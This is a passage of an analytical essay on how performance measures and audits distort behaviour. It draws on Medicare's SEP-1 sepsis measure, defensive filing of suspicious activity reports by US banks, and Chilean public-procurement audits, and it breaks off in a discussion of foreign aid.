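The numbers are small, and it is hard to judge afterwards what a missing test would have shown. But the study is a direct example of the measure penalizing a reasonable decision. It also suggests that the penalty doesn't always control what doctors do, since these hospitals accepted a lower score when they had a strong reason to.

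Something similar may be true of fluids. In the 2025 study, the most common reason for failing SEP-1 was that a patient hadn't received the full volume of fluid in time (31.0% of failures). Some doctors may have been slow, but others probably held back fluid from patients with weak hearts or kidneys. If they had let the measure completely override their judgement, they would have given the full volume.

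### Why harder cases fail and die more often

Patients whose care passes SEP-1 tend to survive more often than those whose care fails. CMS and others have taken this as evidence that the bundle works. But as with the Dutch checklist figures, the gap could arise because the patients who are hardest to treat are more likely both to die and to receive care that fails the measure.

Suppose one patient arrives with a fever and a cough. The doctor suspects pneumonia at once and orders every required step. Another patient arrives confused and in heart failure, with no fever. The team has to scan them, put a line into a large vein and treat the heart while working out whether there is an infection. Giving two litres of fluid quickly could make the heart failure worse, so the doctor gives a little at a time. The team is more likely to miss a deadline with the second patient, who is in greater danger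 even if the team does everything well.

This can produce a survival gap even when passing has no effect on survival. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 are straightforward cases, of whom 10% will die, and 100 are complicated cases, of whom 25% will die, whether or not their care passes. If care passes for 70 of the straightforward cases and 40 of the complicated ones, 17 of the 110 patients whose care passes will die (15.5%), compared with 18 of the 90 whose care fails (20%).

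Rhee and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the charts of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Of the 335 patients whose care passed the measure, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the 255 whose care failed. Clinicians read each chart for details that billing data usually omit and found the failing cases harder in several ways.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No reported fever, chills or shivering | 36.1% | 53.3% |
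| Confusion or other impaired mental state | 28.1% | 36.1% |
| Needed a bedside procedure | 12.2% | 22.4% |
| Another acute condition at the same time | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| Septic shock | 31.9% | 42.0% |

Before any adjustment, passing the measure was associated with 40% lower odds of death (an odds ratio of 0.60, where 1 means no difference). Adjusting for age and long-term illnesses raised the ratio to 0.71. Adding how ill the patients were on arrival raised it to 0.86, and the apparent benefit disappeared when the markers of complexity from the charts raised it to 1.08.

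With so few deaths, though, the final estimate could lie anywhere from 0.61 to 1.91, so the study can't show that the bundle is useless. Adjusting for bedside procedures also removes part of the bundle's benefit if prompt treatment spares some patients a breathing tube. Among patients with septic shock, the ratio barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.53. That result could also be due to chance, but it leaves open the possibility that the bundle helps the sickest patients. Rhee and colleagues (2025) consider their findings most relevant to patients without shock.

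Only 16.5% of the failures were due to late antibiotics, though earlier research had found that giving antibiotics promptly was the most important step. Most of the patients who failed had met the antibiotic deadline or failed on something else first. Comparing passes with failures is therefore a poor way to learn what happens to patients who wait too long for antibiotics, and CMS can't conclude from a low score that a hospital makes them wait.

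### Studies that favour the bundle

The strongest study in favour of the measure is a CMS-led analysis by Townsend and colleagues of Medicare patients at 3,241 hospitals. According to Ford and colleagues, 21.7% of patients whose care met the measure died within 30 days, compared with 30.3% of those whose care did not. When Townsend's team matched patients on their other illnesses, the source of infection and how ill they were, the gap narrowed to 5.7 percentage points, and to 4.1 with stricter matching. If the bundle caused that difference, it would save one life for every 18 to 25 patients treated.

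Ford and colleagues call this the most compelling study in support of SEP-1 but doubt that the matching was close enough. After matching, patients whose care failed the measure were still much more likely to have septic shock. Among patients with shock, death rates were similar whether their care passed (38%) or failed (35%). Townsend's team anticipated one version of this criticism, arguing that vague symptoms shouldn't matter because the clock starts only after a doctor has written down a suspected infection. But in almost two-thirds of cases, reviewers disagree about when the clock started.

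Ford's review found 12 studies that compared patients whose care met the bundle with patients whose care didn't. Five found a benefit for at least some patients, and seven didn't. Of those five, one found lower mortality only in patients without septic shock, and another found it only in patients with septic shock. The review also covered five studies of what happened after SEP-1 began. Only one found a clear benefit, but it didn't account for the possibility that deaths were already falling, and the hospital had launched its own sepsis programme at the same time. None of the 17 studies was a randomized trial.

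Earlier bundles have some support as well. Milano, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Sepsis Bundle Adherence Is Associated with Improved Survival in Severe Sepsis*, studied 4,582 patients at three public hospitals in Los Angeles. Mortality was 17.9% when care met a bundle similar to SEP-1 and 20.4% when it didn't. The gap was wider among patients with pneumonia (21.2% against 28.9%). Over the last 15 months of the study, the monthly death rate fell by almost half while the number of sepsis cases stayed fairly stable, which makes it less likely that the hospitals were just counting milder cases. But the bundle made no clear difference for the three-quarters of patients who first met the criteria in the emergency department. The researchers also had no scores for how ill each patient was. Their bundle required a third less fluid than SEP-1 and exempted patients who already had too much.

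Some steps in the bundle may matter more than completing all of it. *Association of a Care Bundle for Early Sepsis Management With Mortality (2020)* found no better outcomes among patients who received all of SEP-1, but it linked several of the steps to lower mortality or fewer days on vasopressors in patients who arrived with sepsis. Among patients who developed sepsis on a ward, only broad-spectrum antibiotics were linked to lower mortality. Because SEP-1 is scored all-or-nothing, a hospital gets no more credit for giving the antibiotic than for doing a second lactate test.

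Both sides have a stake in the outcome. CMS was evaluating its own measure, and Chanu Rhee and Michael Klompas, who worked on both the 2021 and 2025 studies, had called SEP-1 the "wrong measure" in the title of a 2016 article.

### New York's sepsis rules

New York offers better evidence that a mandate can help. In April 2012, 12-year-old Rory Staunton cut his arm in gym class and died of sepsis within days, after his paediatrician and an emergency department missed the signs. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* describes his parents' campaign for new rules. ContagionLive's *New York State Sepsis Regulations Cut Mortality Rates* explains that since 2013, New York hospitals have had to adopt sepsis protocols, which include antibiotics within three hours and fluids within six. They must also report their patients' outcomes, and the state publicly identifies hospitals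 with unusually high or low mortality.

Jeremy Kahn and colleagues compared New York with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, using more than a million admissions. Sepsis mortality fell by 4.3 percentage points in New York and by 2.9 in the other states, according to Revenue Cycle Advisor's *New York’s sepsis protocols lower death rates, according to JAMA study*. After adjustment, mortality in New York was 3.2 points lower than expected from the trend in the other states. Kahn's team cautioned in *Association Between State Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In hospital Mortality (2019)* that New York started with a different death rate, so other states might not see the same gain.

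The comparison states make this study much stronger than a simple before-and-after count, but it doesn't show that completing the bundle saved the patients. *Decoding Sepsis* cites figures from 183 New York hospitals, where mortality fell from 28.8% to 24.4% over 27 months while completion of the three-hour bundle rose from 53.4% to 64.7%. Even if the extra 11.3% of patients had faced the average risk of death and the bundle had saved all of them who would otherwise have died, mortality would have fallen by only about 3.3 points, not 4.4. Something else must have contributed, such as the general decline in sepsis deaths, faster recognition, or partly completed bundles.

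Hospitals also reported many more sepsis cases after the rules began, so some of the fall may reflect milder illness. Another New York study, of 49,331 patients, found that each hour's delay in antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death. Singer (2019), in *Sepsis*, points out that the benefit of finishing the bundle early appeared only in the third of patients who needed vasopressors.

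New York's rules required more than SEP-1 did. Each hospital had to adopt its own protocol and report deaths as well as completed steps, and the state ran an education campaign. A hospital that ordered more lactate tests without treating patients any better would improve its compliance figures, but it would still be judged on its death rate.

### From payment for reporting to payment for performance

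In its first years, SEP-1 affected a hospital's income only if the hospital failed to report. A hospital that passed 20% of its cases was paid on the same terms as one that passed 80%. In August 2023, CMS announced that it would add SEP-1 to a programme that pays hospitals according to their scores. *25 hospitals with the highest SEP-1 scores* (Bean, 2026) dates the switch to 2024.

The programme withholds 2% of each hospital's basic Medicare payments and redistributes the money by performance. HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by an association of hospital finance staff, puts the pool at about $1.9 billion for the current fiscal year. SEP-1 counts towards the total score this year and in each year to 2032. It is one of six safety measures, and safety is one of four areas in the score, so only a small part of the 2% depends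 on sepsis care.

The before-and-after studies of SEP-1 mostly cover years when a hospital's score did not affect its payment, so they can't show what hospitals will do now that it does. Hospitals might give antibiotics sooner, or they might do more paperwork. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a community hospital where 57% of cases passed. The hospital had already tried a new set of standard orders and monthly education sheets, and its next step was a compulsory paper form.

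England paid hospitals for giving antibiotics within an hour of a sepsis diagnosis. Singer reports that antibiotic use in emergency departments rose markedly but deaths among patients with suspected sepsis didn't fall. Singer also mentions anecdotal reports of hospitals giving the drugs before a doctor had seen the patient.

Brooks reported for Clinician.com that the Sepsis Alliance, a patient charity, supports the change to payment for performance, while the American Hospital Association asked CMS to develop a measure of outcomes instead. Six medical societies also proposed replacing SEP-1 with a measure of outcomes in October 2023. Such a measure would leave doctors free to treat a complicated patient differently, but CMS would have to adjust for how ill each hospital's patients were, which has also made the bundle so hard to evaluate. Counting only deaths in hospital would also reward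 hospitals for transferring patients earlier to hospices and other hospitals.

From fiscal 2030, CMS will cut payments to hospitals where too many sepsis patients return after discharge. It already adjusts hospital payments using scores that count deaths from pneumonia, heart failure and several other conditions, but the measures used for those scores to 2032 don't include deaths from sepsis.

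## Suspicious activity reports in banking

When a bank reports a suspicious customer to the government, the report is itself the work the government wants, whereas a hospital chart describes work that staff have done for a patient. Investigators use these reports to decide whom to look at, so an unnecessary report can make the others less useful, in addition to taking time to write.

### What a bank has to report

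Money laundering means moving money in ways that hide its criminal origin. American banks send two main kinds of report about it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The first is the *currency transaction report*, which a bank files automatically whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

The second, a *suspicious activity report*, requires judgement. Joint guidance from FinCEN and four other regulators (FinCEN, 2025) explains that a bank must file one if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank suspects, or has reason to suspect, certain kinds of wrongdoing. For example, a customer might split a large cash deposit into several small ones to avoid the automatic report. The bank has 30 days to file after it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

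The rules leave "suspicious" vague on purpose. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, points out that launderers can learn a fixed rule and stay just inside it, while a vague rule leaves them unsure where the limit is. The vagueness also makes it harder for banks to know which transactions to report.

Banks risk more by failing to report laundering than by reporting an innocent customer. A bank can face a large fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. In the 2000s, AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file reports. In the year to September 2025, FinCEN imposed penalties of more than $1.3 billion in three cases, one of them against TD Bank, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A bank that reports an innocent customer loses only staff time, which FinCEN once estimated at between half an hour and three hours per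 report. Banks don't pay fines for false alarms, even embarrassing ones such as the report that wrongly named Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

The bank's reasons for not filing are also hard to check afterwards. A branch employee may have known the customer for years and had a good explanation for an odd transfer, but an examiner can't reconstruct that knowledge. A reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong may look the same as negligence. The bank can avoid this risk by filing a report.

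*Defensive filing* means reporting a transaction mainly to avoid a penalty for missing it, whether or not it looks suspicious. Like defensive charting in medicine, it usually produces true records. The customer made the reported transfer, but the bank has no particular reason to think it was criminal.

### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built a model to show how defensive filing could make it harder to catch launderers. The model has one bank, one government and one transaction that is probably legal but might be laundering.

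The bank first decides whether to pay to examine the transaction. If it does, it receives a signal that is usually high for laundering and low for a legal transaction. The bank then chooses whether to report only transactions with a high signal or all transactions. Each report costs something to file.

The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal. It decides how hard to investigate reported transactions and how hard to investigate the rest. Investigations get steeply more expensive as they become more thorough, so the government can't afford to establish the truth about every transaction. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

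Takáts gives the solution in general formulas, but an example with numbers is easier to follow. Suppose there are 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The bank gets 180 high signals, 90 from laundering and 90 from legal transactions. It gets 820 low signals, of which 10 come from laundering. The chance of laundering is therefore 50% after a high signal and about 1.2% after a low one.

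In the model, the government does best to investigate transactions in proportion to their chance of involving laundering. If it can establish the truth about 80% of transactions with a 50% chance, it will do so for about 2% of those with a 1.2% chance and 16% of those with a 10% chance. The chance is 10% when the reports carry no information.

| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
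|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 180 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Transactions the government gets to the bottom of | 160 | 160 |
| Cases of laundering it uncovers | 72 | 16 |

The size of the fine determines which column applies. Suppose a report costs $100 to file. A bank that doesn't report a low-signal transaction pays the fine only if the transaction was laundering and the government finds out, which has a probability of about 1 in 4,200. With a fine of $400,000, the expected penalty is $95, so the bank saves money by not reporting. With a fine of $500,000, it is $119, so the bank reports everything. Raising the fine by a quarter therefore multiplies the number of reports by more than five and reduces the cases uncovered from 72 to 16.

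The bank still needs some fine to make it examine transactions. If each examination costs $10, a fine below about $16,000 is too small. Without any examination or reports, the government would again uncover 16 cases. Reporting everything is therefore as uninformative as reporting nothing, and it costs the bank more. Real banks have many degrees of suspicion, so we expect them to add weaker reports gradually as the fine rises.

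In this example, the highest fine that still works is about $420,000. That ceiling falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and is more likely to catch a missed report. If the harm rose by a fifth, the ceiling would drop to about $350,000, so the $400,000 fine that used to work would make the bank report everything. Takáts therefore thinks the United States may have been wrong to increase fines after the attacks of September 2001.

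Fines can also fail when reports are too cheap to file. If a report cost $1 instead of $100, any fine large enough to make the bank examine its transactions would also make it report them all. Takáts warned that new technology would make reports cheaper, and proposed charging banks a fee for each one. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee would discourage weak reports without making banks poorer overall.

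### Fines, reports and prosecutions from 1996 to 2004

Takáts compared the model with American data and found the expected pattern. Fines and restitution for money laundering, including those paid by individuals, rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's own fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant.

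This evidence only weakly supports the model. The data are national totals for only a few years, with no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines. Prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN began fining banks for missing reports, although other fines were already rising. After 2001, prosecutors may also have had less time for laundering cases, or may have charged the same people with more serious crimes, which would remove them from this count. The central claim is that the average report had become less informative, but nobody measured this.

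The most direct evidence comes from FinCEN, which worried in 2005 that banks thought the way to avoid trouble was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". FinCEN handled the reports, so it was well placed to notice a change, but it was inferring the banks' motives.

A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that banks reported only about 4% of the alerts their computer systems produced. Many of those reports could still be defensive, since an alert is often just an unusual payment.

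### How many reports investigators use

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the 2025 calendar year, of which 2.19 million came from banks, savings associations and credit unions. Ten institutions filed about 45% of the reports counted in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). If each report still takes half an hour to three hours, 4.8 million reports take 2.4 million to 14.4 million hours a year.

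In five of the FBI's programmes, including financial crime and terrorism, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports from the 2025 fiscal year, around 0.4% of the year's total, named someone the FBI was investigating. But this count leaves out investigations by other agencies and any that start later. It also includes reports that may not have helped anyone.

The figures are very different when measured by investigation. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases. In 88.6% of the cases they opened that year, the main subject had appeared in at least one report of some kind. The FBI linked suspicious activity or currency reports to 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime and 15.1% of its active investigations of international terrorism. Both sets of figures can be right, because a small fraction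 of several million reports can cover most of the people in a few thousand cases.

There are better figures for the automatic cash reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4% of those filed between 2014 and 2023. Banks must file these reports whether or not they suspect anything, so the low figure isn't evidence of defensive filing. FinCEN's annual review gives no equivalent share for suspicious activity reports.

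Investigators value the data. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91% of respondents who had searched it found the results valuable for detecting and deterring crime, but only about 1,400 people responded. A similar survey the year before also had about 1,400 responses, out of more than 12,000 users. GAO found response rates as low as 2% to 10% between 2018 and 2022. People who like a service may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

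The banks learn even less about which reports were useful. According to MeriTalk's account of another GAO report, law enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't tell the banks. A bank may learn from a fine that it missed something, but it seldom learns that a report it filed was useless. Congress has told the Justice Department to publish annual statistics on how agencies use the reports, though GAO concluded in 2022 that the department needed a more rigorous method.

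### Low use and low value

A report that nobody has opened may matter years later. FinCEN officials told Treasury OIG (2023), the Treasury's internal auditor, that they keep the data indefinitely.

Reports can also be more useful together than separately. Each year, FinCEN gives awards to investigators who made good use of the data. In the 37 cases nominated in 2025, investigators reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, or more than 400 reports per case. These cases were unusually successful, but they show why it would be a mistake to judge each report by whether it alone led to an arrest.

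Low use may partly reflect poor access. BuzzFeed News reported in 2020 that GAO wanted the Treasury to do more to help law enforcement agencies use the database. By 2025, 464 agencies, including regulators and national security agencies, could search it directly, which is still a small number in a country with thousands of police departments.

How much defensive filing dilutes the information in reports also depends on how investigators use them. In Takáts's model, the government relies only on the reports to decide where to look. In practice, an investigator who already has a suspect can search for that person's name, and pointless reports about other people don't interfere, however many there are. They do harm when investigators go through reports looking for crimes they don't yet know about.

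Only about one in ten of the IRS's criminal investigations in 2025 began with a suspicious activity report. Most uses of the data are therefore probably closer to looking up a known suspect, which makes dilution less of a problem than in the model. But the reports that start an investigation may be especially valuable, because the crime might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the reports have become less valuable for four years in a row, and points to the small share of IRS investigations that begin with one. That share doesn't count investigations that were already under way when a report helped them. It would also fall if the IRS received more leads from elsewhere.

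### Banks that attract criminals

Takáts treats banks as honest informants who want to help but also to avoid fines and paperwork. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues consider the possibility that some banks want criminals' business.

In the model, a bank chooses how strict its reporting policy is. A strict policy reduces the risk of a fine for missing a crime, but it drives away risky customers and the revenue they would have brought in. A bank whose ordinary business is doing badly has more reason to be lax. A lax bank reports a smaller share of its suspicious transactions, but it attracts more criminals and so has more suspicious transactions to report. If the second effect is larger, the lax bank files more reports than a strict one.

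The researchers found that American counties with less profitable banks, weaker bank finances or more competition between banks produced more reports per person. A one-standard-deviation increase in local market concentration, which means less competition, was associated with 11% to 16% fewer reports.

Poor counties might have both struggling banks and more crime, so the researchers looked for changes in banks' finances that were unrelated to local crime. They used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to some banks. When a bank gained money from shale in one state, the number of reports fell in counties elsewhere that had its branches. The main results also held after the researchers controlled for local crime, using reports from casinos and money-transfer businesses as a rough measure.

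This is stronger evidence than Takáts's national trends, at least for the claim that a bank's finances affect how many reports it files. The explanation is less certain because the researchers couldn't observe how strict each bank was or how many criminals it served, and estimated both with a statistical model.

They also tested defensive filing directly. They reasoned that if banks were filing mostly worthless reports to protect themselves, the number of reports shouldn't predict later violations. Banks that filed more were more likely to incur a money-laundering violation afterwards, which fits the idea that they had more criminal customers. But a bank that knows it is under investigation has a strong reason to file defensively, and it might well incur a violation a year or two later. The test therefore counts against the simplest version of defensive filing but doesn't rule out defensive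 filing altogether.

Both accounts could be true of different banks, or of the same bank at different times, but they have opposite implications for fines. A smaller fine will lead an honest but frightened bank to drop its weakest reports, while making it cheaper for a bank tempted by criminals' deposits to ignore suspicious activity. Gao and colleagues studied changes in profits, not fines, so they can't say how large the second effect would be. But in their model, the expected fine is what stops a lax bank from becoming more lax.

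A regulator who sees only the number of reports can't tell whether a rising total reflects more fear among banks, more crime or better detection.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The October 2025 guidance from FinCEN and the bank regulators dealt with three habits that had produced many low-value records. The agencies confirmed that a transaction close to $10,000 isn't enough by itself to require a suspicious activity report. The bank must also have reason to think the customer was trying to avoid the automatic cash report.

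They also told banks that they did not need to conduct a separate review of each reported customer to see whether the activity had continued. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested filing a new report every 90 days on activity that continued. Over the years, banks and examiners had come to treat this suggestion as a requirement to review customers repeatedly.

Finally, the regulators confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision *not* to file. FinCEN had encouraged banks to document these decisions since 2006. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes John Hurley, a senior Treasury official, acknowledging the industry's complaint about the "increasingly onerous level of documentation" involved. A bank that still wants a record can usually write a short statement.

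In the worked example, if filing a report costs $100 and justifying a decision not to file costs $30, the bank saves only $70 by staying silent. The highest fine that works then falls from about $420,000 to $294,000. If the justification costs more than the report, the bank will file even without a fine. Dropping the justification requirement removes this pressure to file without making it any safer for the bank to ignore a real launderer.

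The guidance didn't change the law, and banks may keep writing these justifications in case an examiner asks for them. American doctors kept writing long notes after Medicare stopped counting the items in them. The record number of reports in the 2025 fiscal year doesn't show the guidance's effect, because the year ended before the guidance appeared.

The larger change is still a proposal. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, intended to move them away from a "check-the-box" exercise. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, which would focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering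 Quarterly* (2026).

This resembles another of Takáts's suggestions, a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record. It would reduce the risk of a penalty for an isolated mistake, which encourages defensive filing. But regulators must be able to tell an isolated mistake from a lax policy. Otherwise, the banks that Gao and colleagues worry about would get the same protection as honest ones. Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, reports a continuing debate over whether the changes will make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

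The proposal also leaves the reporting requirements unchanged, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. Raising the dollar thresholds would have a more predictable effect. According to FinCEN analysis that GAO cites, doubling them would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. But a higher threshold excludes small transactions whether or not they are suspicious, and some serious crimes involve little money. The September 2001 attacks cost about half a million dollars, spread over many transfers.

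Helping banks judge their customers better can also reduce the number of weak reports. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports secret, and some had been reluctant to ask customers about odd transactions. In September 2026, regulators clarified that a bank may ask a customer what a payment is for or where the money came from, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists. An innocent customer may be able to explain the payment with an invoice. In Takáts's model, a more accurate signal lowers the fine needed to make a bank attentive and raises the fine at which the bank starts to report everything.

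Regulators still impose large penalties for deliberate failures. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations. The fine was FinCEN's largest against a broker-dealer and its second against the firm.

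## Audits of public purchasing and foreign aid

Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found in *Distortion by Audit* (2024) that after audits, officials who buy goods and services for Chile's public bodies made more of their purchases by a method that leaves an auditor less to examine. Banks that fear a fine for missing a money launderer do nearly the opposite and file more reports.

### Auctions and direct contracts

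A public hospital in Chile that needs new beds can hold an auction on a national online platform. It publishes its criteria in advance, and any qualified firm can bid. The criteria must include something besides price, such as quality or the firm's experience. The platform publishes the bids afterwards, so a losing firm can see whether the hospital followed its criteria and complain if it didn't.

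The hospital can also sign a direct contract with a supplier it picks. The official must give one of 21 justifications, such as an emergency or the lack of any other supplier, but usually needs only one quote. In 2011 and 2012, auctions accounted for 64% of spending on the platform and direct contracts for 18%. Most of the rest was spent on products whose terms a central agency had already settled.

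An auction takes too long in a real emergency and costs too much for a small purchase like a box of pens. Gerardino and colleagues cite some studies in which auctions led to lower prices, and others in which officials with more discretion got better value, particularly in capable governments. But Chile's government thought officials were overusing direct contracts, and it had changed the rules and trained staff to encourage auctions. The comptroller, the national agency that audits public bodies, assumed that if its audits had any effect, they would also lead officials to use more auctions.

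### Public bodies on either side of a cutoff

The comptroller tends to audit bodies that are large or likely to break the rules, so comparing audited bodies with unaudited ones would mislead. But in 2011 and 2012, it also gave each body a score for importance, based on factors such as its budget and staff. For bodies of medium risk, it divided the range of scores into three equal parts and audited a larger share of bodies in the higher parts. A body just above a cutoff was therefore much like one just below it, but more likely to face an audit. The bodies didn't know the score existed, so they couldn't manipulate it. Economists call comparing bodies on either side of such a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

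Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by 16 to 19 percentage points. It also reduced the share of spending that went through auctions by 7 to 9 points, from about two-thirds, and increased the share that went through direct contracts by 6 to 8 points, from about an eighth.

These figures understate the effect of an audit, because the cutoff did not change whether most of the bodies were audited. If the whole shift came from the bodies that were audited only because of the cutoff, their auction share must have fallen by 38 to 49 points. Gerardino and colleagues warn against relying on that estimate, because the jump in audits was too small to make it precise. The study is much stronger evidence that audits reduced the use of auctions than it is of the size of the reduction.

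The timing is consistent with the audits having caused the gap in purchasing. Bodies on the two sides of the cutoff bought in similar ways during the two years before the audits. The gap opened at the start of the audit year and widened as the audits went on. A year later it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. By then, the comptroller had audited many of the comparison bodies too, and officials may have learned from colleagues elsewhere what the auditors looked for.

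More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies. These rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, from about 1% of spending. It is hard to check afterwards whether a purchase was urgent, and an official can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. The audited bodies didn't spend more or buy different kinds of products, so they probably didn't face more real emergencies.

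### Less competition and perhaps higher prices

Officials gave up auctions that attracted several bidders as well as those that attracted only one or two, whose loss might have done little harm. The share of spending that went through auctions with more than three bidders fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the entire increase in direct contracts was in those that required a single quote.

As a result, the chance that a public body bought from a supplier new to it fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, from about 17%. Large firms and firms from other regions also won contracts less often. A government might welcome small local firms winning more work, but the pattern also fits officials favouring suppliers they already know.

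The evidence on prices is weaker. Gerardino and colleagues could compare prices only where the records gave a clear unit, such as litres or kilograms, and these purchases made up 2.2% of spending. Officials hadn't moved away from auctions for these products overall, so the researchers looked separately at the half with the largest changes in auction use. Prices for that half were about 10% to 15% higher at bodies just above the cutoff, though not every version of the estimate was statistically significant. Officials may also have been paying for better quality that the records didn't show. The comparison also leaves out most services, which are harder to specify in an auction.

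### Fifty-three checks against seven

The comptroller's auditors use a checklist with 53 checks aimed mainly at auctions and only 4 to 7 for a direct contract, depending on the contract's size. Some of the auction checks are important, such as whether the hospital wrote its requirements so that only one firm could meet them. Others are minor, such as whether the call for bids gives the full name and email address of the official in charge.

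Suppose an official makes a mistake on 2% of the steps an auditor checks, whichever procedure the official uses, and the auditor catches every mistake. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through n checks without a finding is 0.98ⁿ.

| Procedure | Checks specific to it | Chance of at least one finding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, smallest purchases | 4 | 8% |
| Direct contract, larger purchases | 7 | 13% |
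| Auction | 53 | 66% |

The official is equally careful in every row but is five times as likely to be in trouble after an auction as after a larger direct contract. To bring the risk from an auction down to 13%, the official would have to cut the error rate from 2% to about 0.27%, which is much harder than giving up auctions.

Real audits also include payment and delivery checks that apply to every purchase, so the contrast is less extreme. The comptroller's normal records listed only infractions, so in 2015 it ran extra audits of 105 contracts at 18 public bodies and recorded every check. Auditors made about 19 checks on a direct contract and 51 on an auction, according to the online appendix by Gerardino and colleagues. The auditors found 1.8 infractions per direct contract and, after adjusting for the size and type of purchase, 4.5 per auction.

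These figures imply that roughly one check in eleven found an infraction under either procedure. Officials who held auctions seem to have been no more careless than the others, and had more findings against them because auditors checked more steps. Auctions were also twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation (24% against 12%), but there were so few contracts that the difference could be due to chance.

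Officials seldom lost their jobs over an infraction. In a 2021 survey of 213 purchasing officials, fewer than a fifth thought dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties very likely, while 66% expected a reprimand from a supervisor. Yet 73% considered the consequences at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. The survey is a rough guide to what their predecessors feared, because it took place a decade after the audits and only 27% of the officials who received it answered.

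The researchers had first considered two other explanations, but the evidence counted against both. A body that had just been audited was no less likely to be audited again the next year, which suggests officials weren't expecting the comptroller to leave them alone for a while. Officials also reported spending a median of only five hours on the whole audit, so it probably hadn't kept them too busy to organize auctions.

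### When a longer paper trail is a risk

Audited agents do not always try to make their work easy to check. Audited officials in Chile moved towards direct contracts, which leave much less of a record than auctions, because each extra document gave the auditor another chance to find a mistake. An auction leaves public criteria, a list of bids and a signed record of the decision, and rival firms have good reason to read them.

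This case differs from the earlier worked example in what the verifier penalizes. In that example, the agent lost reward whenever the verifier couldn't reach a clear verdict, so it did better by documenting more. The Chilean auditors mostly penalized proven mistakes. They could rarely settle whether an official's claim of an emergency was justified, and the official apparently suffered little for making it. So agents choose the work likely to lead to the fewest findings against them rather than seeking legibility for its own sake, and the record that work leaves may be long or short.

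The checklist also dealt mostly with how officials bought things, not whether the public got good value. In Prat's model of experts under observation, watching people's actions without seeing the results can push them towards whatever looks safest.

An audit agency might use such a checklist to find as many mistakes as possible in a fixed number of hours. If each extra hour on a step finds fewer mistakes than the last, the agency should spread its time evenly over all the steps. But when officials can choose which procedure to follow, the one with more steps carries a larger expected penalty, so the agency unintentionally discourages its use.

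One remedy is to check only a few randomly chosen steps in each auction, so that auctions and direct contracts face the same number of checks. The auditors would then miss some mistakes they now catch. Alternatively, they could spend much longer on the most important question about a direct contract, whether the official had a good reason to avoid an auction. The comptroller responded to the study by making heavy users of direct contracts more likely to be audited.

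### The measurable parts of foreign aid

Chilean officials could choose between two ways of buying the same bed. In foreign aid, overseers may influence the larger choice of what kind of help an agency offers.

Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, in the early 2000s, made this argument from experience in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010). The term "counter-bureaucracy" comes from William Gormley and refers to the auditors, accountants, lawyers and budget officials who oversee the rest of government. Natsios argues that they ignore a basic principle of development, which is that the programmes easiest to measure precisely do the least to transform a country.

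Natsios divides USAID's work into three kinds. The agency delivered goods and services, such as vaccines and bed nets. It helped countries build institutions that could run without it, such as a health ministry able to organize its own vaccinations. And its staff discussed reforms with ministers, business people and local groups. The agency could count vaccinations and largely control how many it gave. The other two kinds of work took years and depended on local leaders, who might refuse to cooperate.

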